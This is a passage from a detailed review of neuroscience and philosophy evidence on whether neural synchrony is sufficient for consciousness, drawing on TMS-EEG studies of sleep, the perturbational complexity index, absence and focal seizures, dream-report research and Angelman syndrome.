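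When the participants were awake, the response began under the coil after about 15 ms and moved through connected areas in both hemispheres. It started with waves at 20 to 35 Hz, followed by slower ones, and lasted about 300 ms. In light sleep, the first wave was stronger but the later ones were weaker. In deeper non-REM sleep, the first wave was twice as large as in waking, but the response stayed near the coil and ended within 150 ms. Pulses over the parietal cortex, tested in two participants, produced a similar result.

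The larger first wave shows that sleeping neurons still responded strongly, but the signal did not travel. Other studies had found that EEG synchrony between areas persists or even increases in non-REM sleep, so Massimini and colleagues concluded that areas can be synchronized without communicating.

A sleeping brain's response to a pulse can also spread widely. In *Why Does Consciousness Fade in Early Sleep?*, Tononi and Massimini (2008) describe the effects of stronger pulses aimed at the parietal cortex near the midline, an area with unusually widespread connections. Each pulse set off a full slow wave across much of the cortex, but the activity looked much the same each time and had none of the varied sequence seen in waking. Pulses could even trigger a down state when the sleeper's EEG showed only small waves. Tononi and Massimini infer that sleep can restrict the brain's repertoire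 of states even when an ordinary recording shows no slow waves.

According to Tononi's theory, the local response shows a loss of integration and the widespread response shows a loss of differentiation. If researchers measured only how far activity spreads, the widespread response would seem closer to waking than the local one, so they needed a measure on which both would score low.

### How PCI scores the response

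The perturbational complexity index (PCI) is meant to be that measure. Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, compute it as follows:

1. Send many magnetic pulses to one place on the cortex, record the EEG for 300 ms after each, and average the responses. Activity unrelated to the pulse largely cancels out.
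2. Estimate which parts of the cortex produced the averaged signals, and when.
3. Make a grid with a row for each cortical location and a column for each moment. Enter 1 where the activity is significantly different from the level before the pulse, and 0 everywhere else.
4. Compress the grid with the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, which reads it entry by entry and counts the new patterns it meets. Repetition adds little to the count.
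5. Correct the count for the size of the grid and the proportion of 1s, so that a response does not score higher just because it is larger.

If L is the number of entries, c the number of patterns and p the proportion of 1s, the index is:

PCI = c log₂ L / (L H), where H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

H is the entropy of a single entry. A large grid of random entries would have a PCI close to 1. An invented grid of 1,000 locations and 300 moments has an L of 300,000. The algorithm reads it one moment at a time. If every location is active for the first 150 moments and then silent, the algorithm finds only 3 patterns: a 1, a long run of 1s ending in a 0, and a long run of 0s. PCI is then about 0.0002. If only 50 locations respond, all for the same 150 moments, it finds 5 patterns and PCI is about 0.002. Real responses are more irregular and score higher, but the example shows why both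 kinds of sleep response should score low.

Unrelated channels could score highly on the entropy that Mateos and colleagues calculated. Averaging also protects PCI from this weakness, because independent noise does not repeat from pulse to pulse and so little of it reaches the grid.

One participant had a PCI of 0.51 when she was awake. In non-REM sleep, a pulse of the same strength produced a local response and a score of 0.21. A much stronger pulse produced a widespread response, but the score was still only 0.23.

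| Condition | Range of PCI |
|---|---|
| Awake, healthy | 0.44–0.67 |
| Non-REM sleep | 0.18–0.28 |
| Midazolam, deep sedation | 0.23–0.31 |
| Propofol anaesthesia | 0.13–0.30 |
| Xenon anaesthesia | 0.12–0.31 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 0.51–0.62 |
| Minimally conscious state | 0.32–0.49 |
| Vegetative state | 0.19–0.31 |

The waking scores come from 32 people and varied little with the place or strength of the pulse. One participant scored 0.46 in REM sleep and reported a dream on waking, so the index can be high in someone who is asleep and unresponsive. No healthy person judged unconscious scored above 0.31.

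*Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016) tested the index on a larger group of 150 healthy people and communicative patients, all of whom could report whether they had been conscious. According to *Quantifying arousal and awareness in altered states of consciousness*, a cut-off of 0.31 best separated conscious from unconscious conditions in that group.

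A separate team then applied the cut-off to 24 patients with severe brain injuries. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* reports that 11 of the 12 minimally conscious patients scored above it, a sensitivity of 92%. Four of the 11 patients who showed no behavioural sign of awareness also scored above it. Those four may have been conscious but unable to show it, or the index may have misclassified them, and no independent test can yet determine which explanation is correct.

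PCI tracks reported consciousness well but does not explain it. A low score shows that a pulse failed to produce a varied, widespread response, but not what prevented one or whether the neurons were synchronous beforehand.

### Why the signal stops

Massimini and colleagues thought alternation between up and down states was the most likely cause. Strong activity in a sleeping cortex builds up potassium currents, so a pulse may push the neurons beneath the coil into a down state before they can pass on a lasting signal. Experiments on rats fit this idea. *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* reports that PCI collapses under anaesthesia, and that brief periods of apparent neuronal silence seem to prevent complex interactions.

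Sean Hill and Tononi had already shown in a 2005 computer model that the brain's wiring need not change for it to switch from waking to sleep. They simulated parts of two visual areas of the cortex and the connected parts of the thalamus, with thousands of neurons and millions of connections. In waking mode, the neurons fired irregularly, and different visual stimuli activated different groups. Hill and Tononi then imitated the fall in neuromodulators. Increasing the flow of potassium out of the neurons was enough to switch the model into sleep mode, in which it produced slow oscillations and responded to input in a stereotyped way. Connections within the cortex synchronized the oscillations.

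The model therefore gives both specific and stereotyped responses with the same connections. This makes it a closer analogy for sleep than Tononi's small networks, where he lowered Φ by rewiring. It also shows how the same change can both increase slow synchrony and reduce the variety of responses. But a simulation can only show that a mechanism would work, and other mechanisms might work as well.

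In *Breakdown of Effective Connectivity During Slow Wave Sleep*, Esser, Hill and Tononi (2009) used a later model with three cortical areas to compare three explanations for why signals fail to spread. A pulse might trigger a local down state, stronger potassium currents might make neurons less responsive, or the balance of excitation and inhibition might shift towards inhibition. Only the shift towards inhibition reproduced the responses to magnetic pulses. If the model is right, down states are not the main reason a pulse stays local, and the synchrony of slow waves may accompany the failure of communication without causing it.

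### Too much synchrony, too little communication, or both?

Synchrony in deep sleep varies with distance and time scale. Neurons within a region become active and fall silent together far more than in waking, which counts as hypersynchrony at a time scale of about a second. Between regions, this slow activity is usually only partly synchronous and often delayed. Fast rhythms become more synchronous over a few millimetres and apparently less so over longer distances. Signals from one area either fail to reach others or set off the same large wave.

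The first premise is therefore true of sleep if it refers to slow synchrony within regions, but only partly true if it refers to the whole cortex. Together with the second premise, it refutes the claim that any synchrony is enough for consciousness. The gamma recordings show that fast synchrony over short distances is not enough either, which the recordings of absence seizures could not show.

The pulse experiments don't decide between Tononi's theory and Singer's. On Singer's account, distant areas must exchange signals to synchronise selectively, so a failure of communication would disrupt selective synchrony as well as integration. To separate the theories, researchers would need a state in which distant areas still influence one another in varied ways but no longer synchronise, or one in which they still synchronise selectively but no longer give a varied response to a pulse.

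## Is awareness really lost?

Recordings confirm that some kinds of slow synchrony occur in both absence seizures and deep sleep, but they cannot confirm the argument's second premise, that experience is missing. The evidence for that premise comes from behaviour and memory. One genuine case of synchrony without experience would complete the argument, even if experience persists in some seizures and some periods of deep sleep, but such a case is difficult to identify.

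### Bayne's case for some remaining experience

The philosopher Tim Bayne (2011), in *The presence of consciousness in absence seizures*, argues that many patients may keep some minimal experience during a seizure. Some theorists ascribe consciousness only to those who can report their experience, which would exclude nearly every patient in an absence seizure. Bayne rejects this as a general requirement because it would also exclude infants, many animals and many people with brain injuries. He prefers to look for signs of purposeful, voluntary action, which doctors already use to distinguish minimally conscious patients from vegetative ones after severe brain injury.

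Some people act purposefully during seizures. Bayne retells a case that the neurologist John Hughlings-Jackson published in 1889, in which a doctor examined a patient and wrote down a diagnosis while the doctor himself was having a seizure. The next day he examined the patient again and reached the same diagnosis. Another man would set out for work by bicycle and occasionally find himself riding home, with no memory of turning round.

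A sceptic can reply that people do many things unconsciously. Bayne answers that acting without noticing what one is doing is different from acting without any experience. The cyclist may have seen the road even if he did not monitor his decision to turn round. Bayne also doubts that the brain's unconscious visual system for guiding movement could manage such actions alone, since it can steer a hand towards an object but does not choose the object. He adds that even if people sometimes act purposefully without being conscious, purposeful action can still be evidence of consciousness, as long as it makes consciousness more likely.

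A patient's behaviour is stronger evidence of consciousness if unconscious people rarely behave the same way. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of being conscious. If conscious patients show some behaviour 60% of the time and unconscious patients show it 20% of the time, seeing it raises the probability of consciousness to 75%. If unconscious patients show it 50% of the time, the probability rises only to about 55%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for seizures.

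The main weakness of Bayne's argument is that he uses "absence seizure" more broadly than the synchrony debate does. He includes focal seizures, which begin in one part of the brain, often the temporal lobe, and can last for minutes. The cyclist's case comes from a chapter on temporal lobe epilepsy, and neurologists usually place Hughlings-Jackson's doctor in the same category. Writing up a diagnosis or cycling home takes longer than a 10-second spike-and-wave discharge. These cases show that people can forget what they did during a seizure, but provide little evidence about experience during the discharges used to argue against sufficiency.

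### What people can do and remember

Researchers test awareness in absence seizures with much simpler tasks. *A machine‐learning approach for predicting impaired consciousness in absence epilepsy* describes two, in which young patients watch letters appear on a screen once a second. They press a button only when they see an X in the harder task, and for every letter in the easier one. The researchers call a seizure "spared" if the patient responds correctly more than 75% of the time and "impaired" if less than 25%.

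Continued tapping is weak evidence of experience, because a patient could keep pressing once per second without seeing any letters. Picking out the X is better evidence, because it requires the patient to tell the letters apart. Failure at either task is harder to interpret, since a patient may see the letter but be unable to press the button.

According to *What Does Epilepsy Tell Us About the Neural Correlates of Consciousness?*, most absence seizures impair consciousness but some do not. The paper judges this mostly by behaviour. Bayne cites a review that ranked abilities by how easily seizures disrupt them. Answering questions is the most vulnerable, then reading or counting aloud, then holding items in short-term memory. Simple movements on command are the most likely to survive. Some of the evidence comes from focal seizures, so the ranking may not hold for absence seizures. In the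 rats that McCafferty and colleagues tested, even licking for a reward usually stopped.

A patient's failure to respond can be misleading, as one of Bayne's cases shows. A nine-year-old boy with a vacant look ignored four forceful requests to close his eyes. When the doctor asked whether he could hear, he promptly said yes, but he then ignored two more requests. After the seizure, he remembered being asked to close his eyes, so he had evidently understood some of what was said without acting on it. Bayne considers this selective failure a problem for the global workspace theory, since information that the whole network can access should be able to guide action as well as speech and memory. Bayne does not say what type of seizure it was.

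More often, people remember nothing. *Molecular Mechanisms Underlying the Generation of Absence Seizures* gives the example of a child who stops counting when a seizure starts, then resumes where she left off with no memory of the interruption. Her brain retains the last number through the seizure, but storing a number for a few seconds may not require experience. In interviews for *Children's understanding of epilepsy*, which covers several kinds of seizure, one child said that during a seizure "you just, feel, nothing". Others relied on their parents' descriptions.

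Adults are often wrong even about whether they have had a seizure. *How accurately do adult patients report their absence seizures?* (Pizarro, O'Sullivan and Walker, 2023) compared patients' diaries with EEG recordings. The 22 patients who were also filmed noted only 26% of their absence seizures, although every seizure counted in this group had a visible effect on behaviour. In the full group of 42 patients, only 24% of the 759 seizures in the diaries matched a seizure on the EEG.

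A patient who does not notice a seizure may have had no experience during it, may have forgotten the experience, or may have stayed aware enough that nothing seemed wrong. Seizure diaries cannot distinguish between these possibilities. When a patient stops even the simplest task and later remembers nothing, loss of awareness is the most straightforward explanation, so these seizures are the best candidates for a counterexample to the claim that synchrony is enough for consciousness. Seizures in which she can still do a task such as picking out an X are much weaker candidates, however regular the discharge looks.

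### How often people have experiences in non-REM sleep

Sleep researchers can wake people and ask whether they were experiencing anything. People report an experience after about 40–60% of awakenings from non-REM sleep and about 85% from REM sleep (Wong, Herzog and colleagues, 2025, *A dream EEG and mentation database*). These figures include anything a person can recall, even a single image or thought.

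Earlier estimates for non-REM sleep ranged from 7% in an early laboratory study to as much as 70% in later research, according to *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!* In a 1959 study, people who remembered dreams on most nights reported one after 53% of non-REM awakenings, compared with 17% for people who seldom remembered any. This difference could reflect differences in memory as much as in experience.

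Wong and colleagues assembled a database of 2,643 awakenings from 20 studies and examined the EEG before 778 non-REM awakenings from six of those studies. People described an experience after 456 of the 778 awakenings (59%) and reported none after 252 (32%). In the remaining 70 cases, known as "white dreams", people felt sure they had been experiencing something but could not say what. These cases show that an experience can leave almost no trace in memory, so some people who report no experience may have had one and forgotten it completely.

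Non-REM sleep includes light sleep, and across the whole database, people reported fewer experiences when they woke from deeper stages, so the 59% figure is probably too high for slow-wave sleep. Still, people often have experiences during slow-wave sleep, so the sleep stage alone is not a counterexample to the claim that synchrony is enough for consciousness. An opponent of that claim has to point to periods of slow-wave sleep after which people report having had no experience, and assume that at least some of those reports are accurate.

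### Can an EEG distinguish dreaming from dreamless sleep?

If experience depends on what happens in particular parts of the cortex, dreams could occur while slow waves continue elsewhere. In 2017 Francesca Siclari and colleagues reported evidence for this from 32 people. They repeatedly woke the participants and used 256 electrodes to estimate where the brain activity before each awakening came from. Before awakenings that produced a dream report, activity at 1 to 4 Hz was weaker in the parietal and occipital regions at the back of the cortex. Activity at 20 to 50 Hz was stronger there and in parts of the frontal and temporal lobes. The team then used these signals to predict dream reports in real time, waking people when slow activity fell below a threshold and fast activity rose.

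Wong, Noreika and colleagues (2020), in *The Dream Catcher experiment*, put such findings to a blinded test. One team woke nine people from non-REM sleep and selected six one-minute EEG recordings from each, three that preceded a dream report and three that preceded a report of no experience. A second team received the 54 recordings without labels and had to sort them, using the strength of different EEG frequencies, eye movements and muscle activity. The first team then revealed more information in stages:

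| Step | What the second team knew | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about individual recordings | 29 of 54 |
| 2 | Which recordings formed pairs, one with a dream and one without, from the same person | 16 of 27 |
| 3 | Also which recordings came from the same person | 16 of 27 |
| 4 | Also which of each person's recordings belonged to the same condition | 4 of 9 |
| 5 | Also which 27 recordings belonged to one condition and which 27 to the other | 0 of 1 |

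The second team never did significantly better than chance. In the final step, they only had to decide which half of the recordings contained the dreams. They applied Siclari's published measures of slow and fast activity, along with one from another study, and chose the wrong half.

This does not refute Siclari's finding, because the test could reliably detect only very large differences. With 27 pairs, the analysts would have needed 20 correct answers, or 74%, to beat chance by the usual statistical standard. They also had only 29 electrodes, which made it harder to locate activity at the back of the brain, and the dreams they selected were simple, static scenes. Alternatively, slow waves may indicate how deeply someone is sleeping. People report fewer dreams from deeper sleep, so slow waves could predict dream reports without being directly connected to dreaming. Wong and colleagues matched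 the sleep stages in the two conditions, which may have removed this indirect relation.

The larger database suggests that EEG frequencies carry some information about dreaming, but not much. Wong, Herzog and colleagues trained a program to distinguish non-REM recordings with a reported experience from those without one. Its average score was 0.586, meaning that if given one recording of each kind, it would rank the one with the experience higher about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The blinded analysts also got 59% of the pairs right. The methods differed, so the match may be a coincidence, but a test with only 27 pairs would usually miss a relation about that weak.

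Researchers cannot yet tell from a minute of slow-wave sleep whether the sleeper is having an experience. For now, they have to rely on the sleeper's report to find periods of synchrony without experience, which would count against the claim that synchrony is enough for consciousness.

### Could dreamless sleep contain experience?

The philosophers Evan Thompson and Jennifer Windt argue that even dreamless sleep may contain some experience. Windt was one of the blinded analysts in the Dream Catcher experiment. On their view, a sleeper could have a bare feeling of being aware, with no images, thoughts or story. Someone who wakes from such a state might truthfully say that nothing was going through her mind.

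Thompson suggests that the usual question contributes to the problem, because asking people what was going through their minds leads them to look for objects of thought. Asking what they were feeling might produce different answers, such as that the sleep was peaceful or restless. He also notes that some yogic and Buddhist traditions hold that meditators can learn to notice awareness in deep sleep.

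His argument also applies to the evidence from magnetic pulses. When signals fail to spread through a sleeping brain, the sleeper probably cannot pay attention, hold information in working memory or guide her actions. But philosophers dispute whether experience requires these abilities, and if it doesn't, she may still be having experiences. PCI has the same problem, because researchers set its cut-off by comparing scores with people's reports.

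Thompson and Windt show that experience in dreamless sleep is possible, not that it occurs. If it always occurred, dreamless sleep would not be a counterexample to the claim that synchrony is sufficient for consciousness, and Tononi's theory would lose one of its main sources of support. But an experience that leaves no report or memory is very hard to test for. Anyone who defended sufficiency by appealing to such experiences would have to explain why they could not also occur in coma or deep anaesthesia. If they could, almost any claim that someone is unconscious would be impossible to establish.

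### Large slow waves in people who are awake

Some people show large slow waves or spike-and-wave discharges while they are plainly conscious. These cases count against the claim that slow synchrony by itself abolishes awareness, but not against the claim that synchrony is enough for consciousness.

Children with Angelman syndrome are the best-studied case. This rare genetic disorder causes intellectual disability, and most children who have it do not develop functional speech. When awake, they act with purpose, imitate other people and may communicate through gestures or devices. Yet their EEG shows large delta waves (1 to 4 Hz) whether they are awake or asleep. At 2.8 Hz, close to the rate of a human spike-and-wave discharge, the waves have more than ten times the power found in typically developing children.

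Frohlich, Bird and colleagues (2020), in *High-voltage, diffuse delta rhythms coincide with wakeful consciousness and complexity*, asked whether these children's brain activity was nevertheless more varied when they were awake. They compared waking and sleeping EEGs from 35 children aged 1 to 10, using two measures of how varied and unpredictable each channel's signal was. One was based on the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, which PCI also uses. Both were higher during waking, except that the second measure showed no increase at the slowest time scales.

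The researchers then ran a stricter comparison between the waking periods with the strongest delta waves and the sleeping periods in which dreams seemed least likely, judging by the balance of slow and fast activity towards the back of the head. Waking still scored higher, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation on both measures. The difference remained when they adjusted for the strength of the delta waves.

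Tense neck muscles may have added some fast activity to the waking recordings, but this cannot easily explain the result, because Lempel-Ziv complexity also rose at slow time scales. A more serious limitation is that both measures are calculated one channel at a time, so they capture the variety of activity but not its integration. The team also had no typically developing children for comparison and could not determine sleep stages. The results support the modest conclusion that large delta waves can coexist with awareness and with more varied activity than in sleep.

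Spike-and-wave discharges can also occur without any obvious impairment. In *Consciousness Among Delta Waves*, Frohlich, Toker and Monti describe a girl whose doctors first recorded discharges at 2.5 to 3.5 Hz when she was 8. The pattern persisted over nine years of follow-up, with no seizures, changes in behaviour or disturbance of consciousness. They also describe two patients with "phantom" absence seizures, whose EEGs looked typical of absence seizures but who had only mild problems with attention and planning. Neither the patients nor their doctors noticed the seizures.

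These cases are few, but they matter because the rhythm is so similar to the one that accompanies unresponsiveness in other people. If the girl was aware throughout, a spike-and-wave discharge recorded at the scalp is not enough to remove awareness. It is also a less reliable sign that a child who stops responding has lost all experience. Such a child could still be unaware, however, because the activity of her neurons could differ greatly from the girl's even if their EEGs look alike.

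A few similar cases occur under anaesthesia. In a study of 90 patients cited by Frohlich, Toker and Monti, three squeezed a hand on command after receiving propofol, even though their EEGs showed strong frontal delta waves. Large slow waves at the back of the head do not always abolish awareness either. One man who was delirious after heart surgery had them while he was awake with his eyes open.

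The psychedelic drug 5-MeO-DMT raises a further question about how much we can infer from a large brain wave. *Complex slow waves in the human brain under 5-MeO-DMT* (2025) reports EEG recordings from 29 healthy people before and after they inhaled 12 milligrams of the drug. Slow rhythms became stronger, but they stopped travelling forwards and backwards across the cortex in their usual way. Their patterns varied from place to place and did not repeat, unlike the stereotyped waves that strong magnetic pulses trigger during sleep.

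Animal recordings show that the waves can occur during wakefulness as well as sleep. Mice in *Vigilance state dissociation induced by 5-MeO-DMT in mice* were clearly awake while their EEGs showed slow oscillations characteristic of non-REM sleep. In awake rats, *5-MeO-DMT induces sleep-like LFP spectral signatures in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* found stronger delta activity and weaker gamma activity in the hippocampus.

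The human evidence is less consistent. *Exploring 5-MeO-DMT as a pharmacological model for deconstructed consciousness* found weaker alpha and beta rhythms, but no significant increase in slow ones. It averaged its EEG measures over the whole drug experience, which could hide a brief change. Some participants described losing all sense of having a body or a personal story, so the drug can alter experience profoundly without ending it.

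The 2025 results seem to fit Tononi's theory only in part. Slow waves that differ from place to place leave more room for differentiation than slow waves that repeat, but the same study found that faster shifts of activity across the whole brain became harder and that activity settled into a more stable pattern. This does not look like a simple increase in the brain's repertoire. Results for a related drug, DMT, fit the theory better. In *Human brain effects of DMT assessed via EEG-fMRI*, people who rated their experience as more intense had larger increases in both delta power and the variety of their EEG signals.

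### How a loud rhythm can mask varied activity

Tononi has compared the dreamless brain to a totalitarian society in which everyone raises and lowers their arms together. Large delta waves in a conscious child seem to contradict this explanation of unconsciousness. Frohlich, Bird and colleagues suggest that the child's brain is more like a sports arena in which a small group chanting in unison drowns out thousands of private conversations. On this view, a small share of neurons produces the large delta waves by acting in synchrony, while the rest continue their separate activity.

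The comparison works because synchronous signals add up to a much larger total than independent ones. Suppose an electrode picks up waves of equal size from a million small patches of cortex. If 10,000 patches rise and fall together, their combined wave is 10,000 times as large as one patch's. The other 990,000 are independent and mostly cancel out, so their combined signal is typically only about √990,000, or 995, times as large as one patch's. The synchronous 1% therefore produces a signal about ten times as large as the rest combined, and the EEG would show one dominant rhythm even though 99% of the patches weren't following it.

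Some evidence supports this explanation. Frohlich, Toker and Monti report that about a tenth of the electrodes placed inside the brains of 18 adults with epilepsy showed large delta waves while the patients were awake, often for days. Most of these electrodes were outside the area where the seizures began. In mice with a version of Angelman syndrome, strong delta rhythms also appear in the visual cortex during waking. But nobody has recorded enough neurons in children with the syndrome to measure how many take part in the rhythm.

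In children with Angelman syndrome, "hypersynchronous" may describe only local activity. If a single group of synchronous neurons produced the delta waves, the waves at different electrodes would be highly coherent. An earlier study found that delta coherence across the scalp was about the same as in typically developing children, so Frohlich, Bird and colleagues think many separate groups may produce the waves. The size of the waves suggests strong synchrony within each group, but there is no evidence of unusual synchrony between distant areas. Angelman syndrome is therefore good evidence that strong local synchrony at 1 to 4 Hz can coexist with awareness, but it does not show that awareness could survive if most of the cortex followed the same slow rhythm.

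Tononi can use masking to reconcile these cases with his theory, but then a large rhythm on the scalp does not prove that varied activity is absent during seizures either. If a child's neurons skip many cycles of the discharge, as most do in rodents, some of the activity that supports experience could continue beneath the rhythm. To explain why the child stops responding, Tononi would need evidence that this activity is no longer varied or can no longer influence other areas, and the size of the EEG waves cannot show this.

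## Does excess synchrony cause the loss of awareness?

Synchrony may accompany a seizure without causing the loss of awareness. Some researchers think it is the cause, because neurons locked into a common rhythm cannot do their normal work. Others think a seizure shuts down the systems that keep the cortex awake, or stops signals from travelling beyond the first cortical areas they reach. Much of the evidence comes from temporal lobe seizures, which are focal, so it may not apply to absence seizures.

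### Synchrony between distant areas

In 2009, Marie Arthuis and colleagues published the main evidence that excess synchrony impairs consciousness. They measured synchrony between pairs of brain regions during temporal lobe seizures and linked stronger synchrony to loss of consciousness.

Dheer, Pati and colleagues (2018), in *Ictal and Post Ictal Impaired Consciousness due to Enhanced Mutual Information*, describe the score that Arthuis and colleagues devised, which covers whether the patient responds, looks at things, knows she is having a seizure, behaves appropriately and remembers the episode. During the seizures, structures within the temporal lobe became more strongly linked to one another and to the thalamus and parietal cortex. The proposed explanation is that so much synchrony overloads the areas involved in conscious processing.

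The measure of synchrony, h², is calculated over two-second windows. For each pair of signals, it is the proportion of the variation in one that a curve based on the other can predict, at whichever tested delay between them gives the highest value. If activity in the parietal cortex always followed activity in the hippocampus by 50 ms, the pair could score close to the maximum of 1, even though 50 ms is two cycles of a 40 Hz rhythm.

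A two-second window is also too long to follow selective synchrony. It covers 80 cycles at 40 Hz and about eight of the changes that Singer expects when a person looks around a scene. Arthuis and colleagues did not separate the signals by frequency either, so a large slow wave could dominate the score. Their results show that activity in distant regions became more mutually predictable, but not that neurons in those regions fired together within gamma cycles.

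Synchrony and impairment could also rise together for some other reason. Dheer and colleagues point out that synchrony tends to peak towards the end of a seizure, perhaps because synchrony helps to stop the seizure. Consciousness is usually most impaired late in a seizure too. Anything else that builds up over the same period, such as the number of brain areas involved, would also correlate with the loss of awareness.

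Dheer and colleagues used mutual information to measure synchrony in 23 seizures from 11 patients. Among the electrodes where the seizures began, synchrony was higher in the second half of a seizure than in the first, and the difference was significant in the beta and gamma bands. They took this as support for Arthuis and colleagues, but the test did not compare seizures that impaired consciousness more with seizures that impaired it less.

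When they compared individual seizures, they found no simple relation between synchrony and impairment. In one seizure, mutual information in the beta and gamma bands stayed below 4 on their scale, and the patient's impairment score afterwards was 6. In another of the same patient's seizures, which had more synchrony, mutual information was almost always above 4 and reached 20, but he was less impaired, with a score of 4.

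Two seizures are too few to show that this pattern is general. Dheer and colleagues also did not closely repeat the 2009 study. They scored consciousness after the seizures instead of during them, and they had no electrodes in the thalamus or parietal cortex, where some of the links in the 2009 study ended. Their results are compatible with the over-synchronisation account but do not justify the words "due to" in the paper's title.

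### The network inhibition hypothesis

Damage to one temporal lobe does not normally abolish consciousness, so it is puzzling that a seizure confined to one can do so. The neurologist Hal Blumenfeld and his laboratory at Yale explain this with the network inhibition hypothesis, according to which the seizure disrupts the arousal systems beneath the cortex. *Lateral septal inhibition of nucleus basalis through direct and indirect pathways* presents a modified version. One route from the seizure to the rest of the cortex would run as follows:

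1. A seizure in the hippocampus excites the lateral septum, a nearby structure whose neurons mostly inhibit others.
2. The lateral septum inhibits the nucleus basalis, which supplies much of the cortex with acetylcholine. The seizure also reduces the excitation that arousal systems normally receive.
3. The cortex receives less acetylcholine.
4. Neurons in the frontal and parietal cortex fall into a slow rhythm like that of deep sleep, even though the seizure has not spread there.

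The last step is plausible because acetylcholine normally suppresses the potassium currents that produce down states in sleep. In 2010, Dario Englot and colleagues reported evidence for the sleep-like state, using recordings of 63 seizures from electrodes inside patients' brains. When temporal lobe seizures impaired consciousness, fast seizure activity in the temporal lobes coincided with waves of 1 to 2 Hz in the frontal and parietal cortex.

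Animal experiments support the earlier steps. *Decreased cholinergic neuronal firing in a mouse model of temporal lobe seizures* reports that neurons that release acetylcholine fire less during these seizures. *Slow and fast cortical cholinergic arousal is reduced in a mouse model* reports reduced acetylcholine signalling in the cortex and describes earlier rat recordings in which cortical neurons alternated between up and down states.

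The hypothesis explains how a local seizure can impair the whole brain, and it could also explain the 2009 results. If the thalamus and parietal cortex share a slow rhythm because both have lost arousal, their h² score may rise even if the synchrony itself does no harm. The failure of the arousal systems would then cause both the synchrony and the loss of awareness.

But the two accounts are compatible. *Consciousness alteration in focal epilepsy is related to loss of signal complexity* distinguishes awareness, which depends on connections within the cortex, from wakefulness, which depends on pathways that reach the cortex through the thalamus. A seizure could impair awareness through excess synchrony and wakefulness through network inhibition. The paper's main finding is that signals become less complex when consciousness is altered, which also fits Tononi's view that consciousness needs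 differentiated activity.

Network inhibition does not explain the loss of awareness in every seizure. *Distinct signatures of loss of consciousness* (Juan, Górska and colleagues, 2023) compared 129 focal seizures that impaired awareness with 50 that started in one area, then spread to both sides of the brain and caused convulsions (tonic-clonic seizures). The recordings came from 3,386 electrodes in 41 patients. The focal seizures produced sleep-like activity in the cortex, as Blumenfeld's laboratory would predict.

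The tonic-clonic seizures impaired consciousness more deeply, even before the convulsions began. At that stage, slow waves weakened and fast activity strengthened in the temporal lobe and towards the back of the brain. Once the convulsions started, all the patients lost consciousness. Slow waves then increased at the back of the brain, but signs of cortical activation also increased across a wide area. Juan and colleagues had recordings of neuronal firing for three of these seizures, and in all three, firing rose and stayed high even far from where the seizure had started. A sleep-like state of the cortex therefore does not by itself explain why these patients lost consciousness.

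The tonic-clonic seizures may also be stronger evidence against the claim that gamma synchrony is enough for consciousness. High-gamma activity, at the upper end of the gamma band and above, increased throughout the brain when the convulsions started, and Juan and colleagues describe it as especially synchronous in deep parts of the brain. If neurons were firing together within individual cycles, then gamma synchrony occurred in a highly active cortex without consciousness. But an increase in activity does not show that neurons were firing together in this way.

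### Stronger absence seizures impair patients more

Absence seizures are a useful comparison because the same patient can respond normally during one seizure and not at all during another. In *Mechanism of impaired consciousness in absence seizures*, Guo, Kim and colleagues (2016) recorded 1,032 seizures in 39 children and adolescents who were doing the letter tasks described in the previous section. Correct responses fell from 84% between seizures to 36% during them in the harder task, picking out an X, and from 83% to 58% in the easier one. In most seizures, the success rate was either very high or very low.

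The comparison of brain activity in spared and impaired seizures used far fewer than 1,032 seizures. It included 205 recorded with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen, and 56 recorded with a dense EEG cap. Both kinds of seizure involved the same widespread networks, but the signals were stronger when the patient stopped responding:

| Measure | Spared seizures | Impaired seizures |
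|---|---|---|
| EEG power at 2.5–4 Hz, front of the head (multiple of the level before the seizure) | 24.8 | 50.4 |
| EEG power at 2.5–4 Hz, middle | 13.3 | 35.4 |
| EEG power at 2.5–4 Hz, back | 24.6 | 41.6 |
| fMRI signal change, default-mode network | 0.40% | 0.57% |
| fMRI signal change, task-positive network | 0.39% | 0.53% |
| fMRI signal change, sensory and motor areas and thalamus | 0.34% | 0.41% |
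| Average duration | 3.8 s | 7.9 s |

The default-mode network is most active when people are not occupied with a task, and the task-positive network is more active when they are. Seizures with impairment lasted longer, but their duration does not explain the other differences, because the EEG was already stronger at the start. The fMRI signals diverged about 10 seconds before the discharge appeared. Guo and colleagues infer that the brain may already be in a vulnerable state when some seizures begin. A fall in arousal could be part of that state, although they did not measure arousal separately.

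An EEG can become stronger without more synchrony if more neurons contribute to it. Power at the front of the head was about twice as high in impaired seizures, and because power depends on the square of a wave's height, the waves were about 1.4 times as tall. In a 3 Hz rhythm, this increase could come from 41% more neurons contributing with the same timing. It could also come from the same neurons becoming more synchronized, with the standard deviation of their timing shrinking from 50 ms to about 23 ms.

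The fMRI results suggest that timing is not the only difference between seizures that impair awareness and those that spare it. Blood oxygen changes over seconds, so it should depend more on the amount of activity than on whether neurons are active within the same few milliseconds. Guo and colleagues propose that the impairing seizures involve more neurons, more intense activity, or both. But blood oxygen is an imperfect guide to firing, as McCafferty and colleagues showed in rats.

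Differences between patients could also explain some of the difference between the two kinds of seizure. Only 11 patients had both kinds during fMRI. Their signals were stronger in the seizures that impaired them, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the EEG group, only three patients had both kinds, and their results matched those of the whole group. The study therefore gives good evidence that stronger seizures impair people more, but weaker evidence about why the same person responds during one seizure and not the next.

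### Sensory signals still reach the cortex

According to an older explanation, the spike-and-wave rhythm stops the thalamus from passing sensory signals to the cortex. Chipaux, Vercueil and colleagues (2013), in *Persistence of Cortical Sensory Processing during Absence Seizures*, tested this by flashing a light twice a second at 13 children with absence epilepsy. The children did not respond during their seizures or remember the flashes afterwards, but the flashes still produced clear responses in the EEG at the back of the head. These responses averaged 18.0 microvolts during seizures and 6.2 between seizures. They peaked 110 ms after the flash, compared with 148 ms in seven children without epilepsy.

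To check whether the discharge itself was producing these apparent responses, the researchers averaged stretches of EEG taken at random times during seizures. The discharge largely cancelled out and no similar wave appeared. The flashes may still have slightly shifted the timing of the discharge, which could have made the response look larger than it was.

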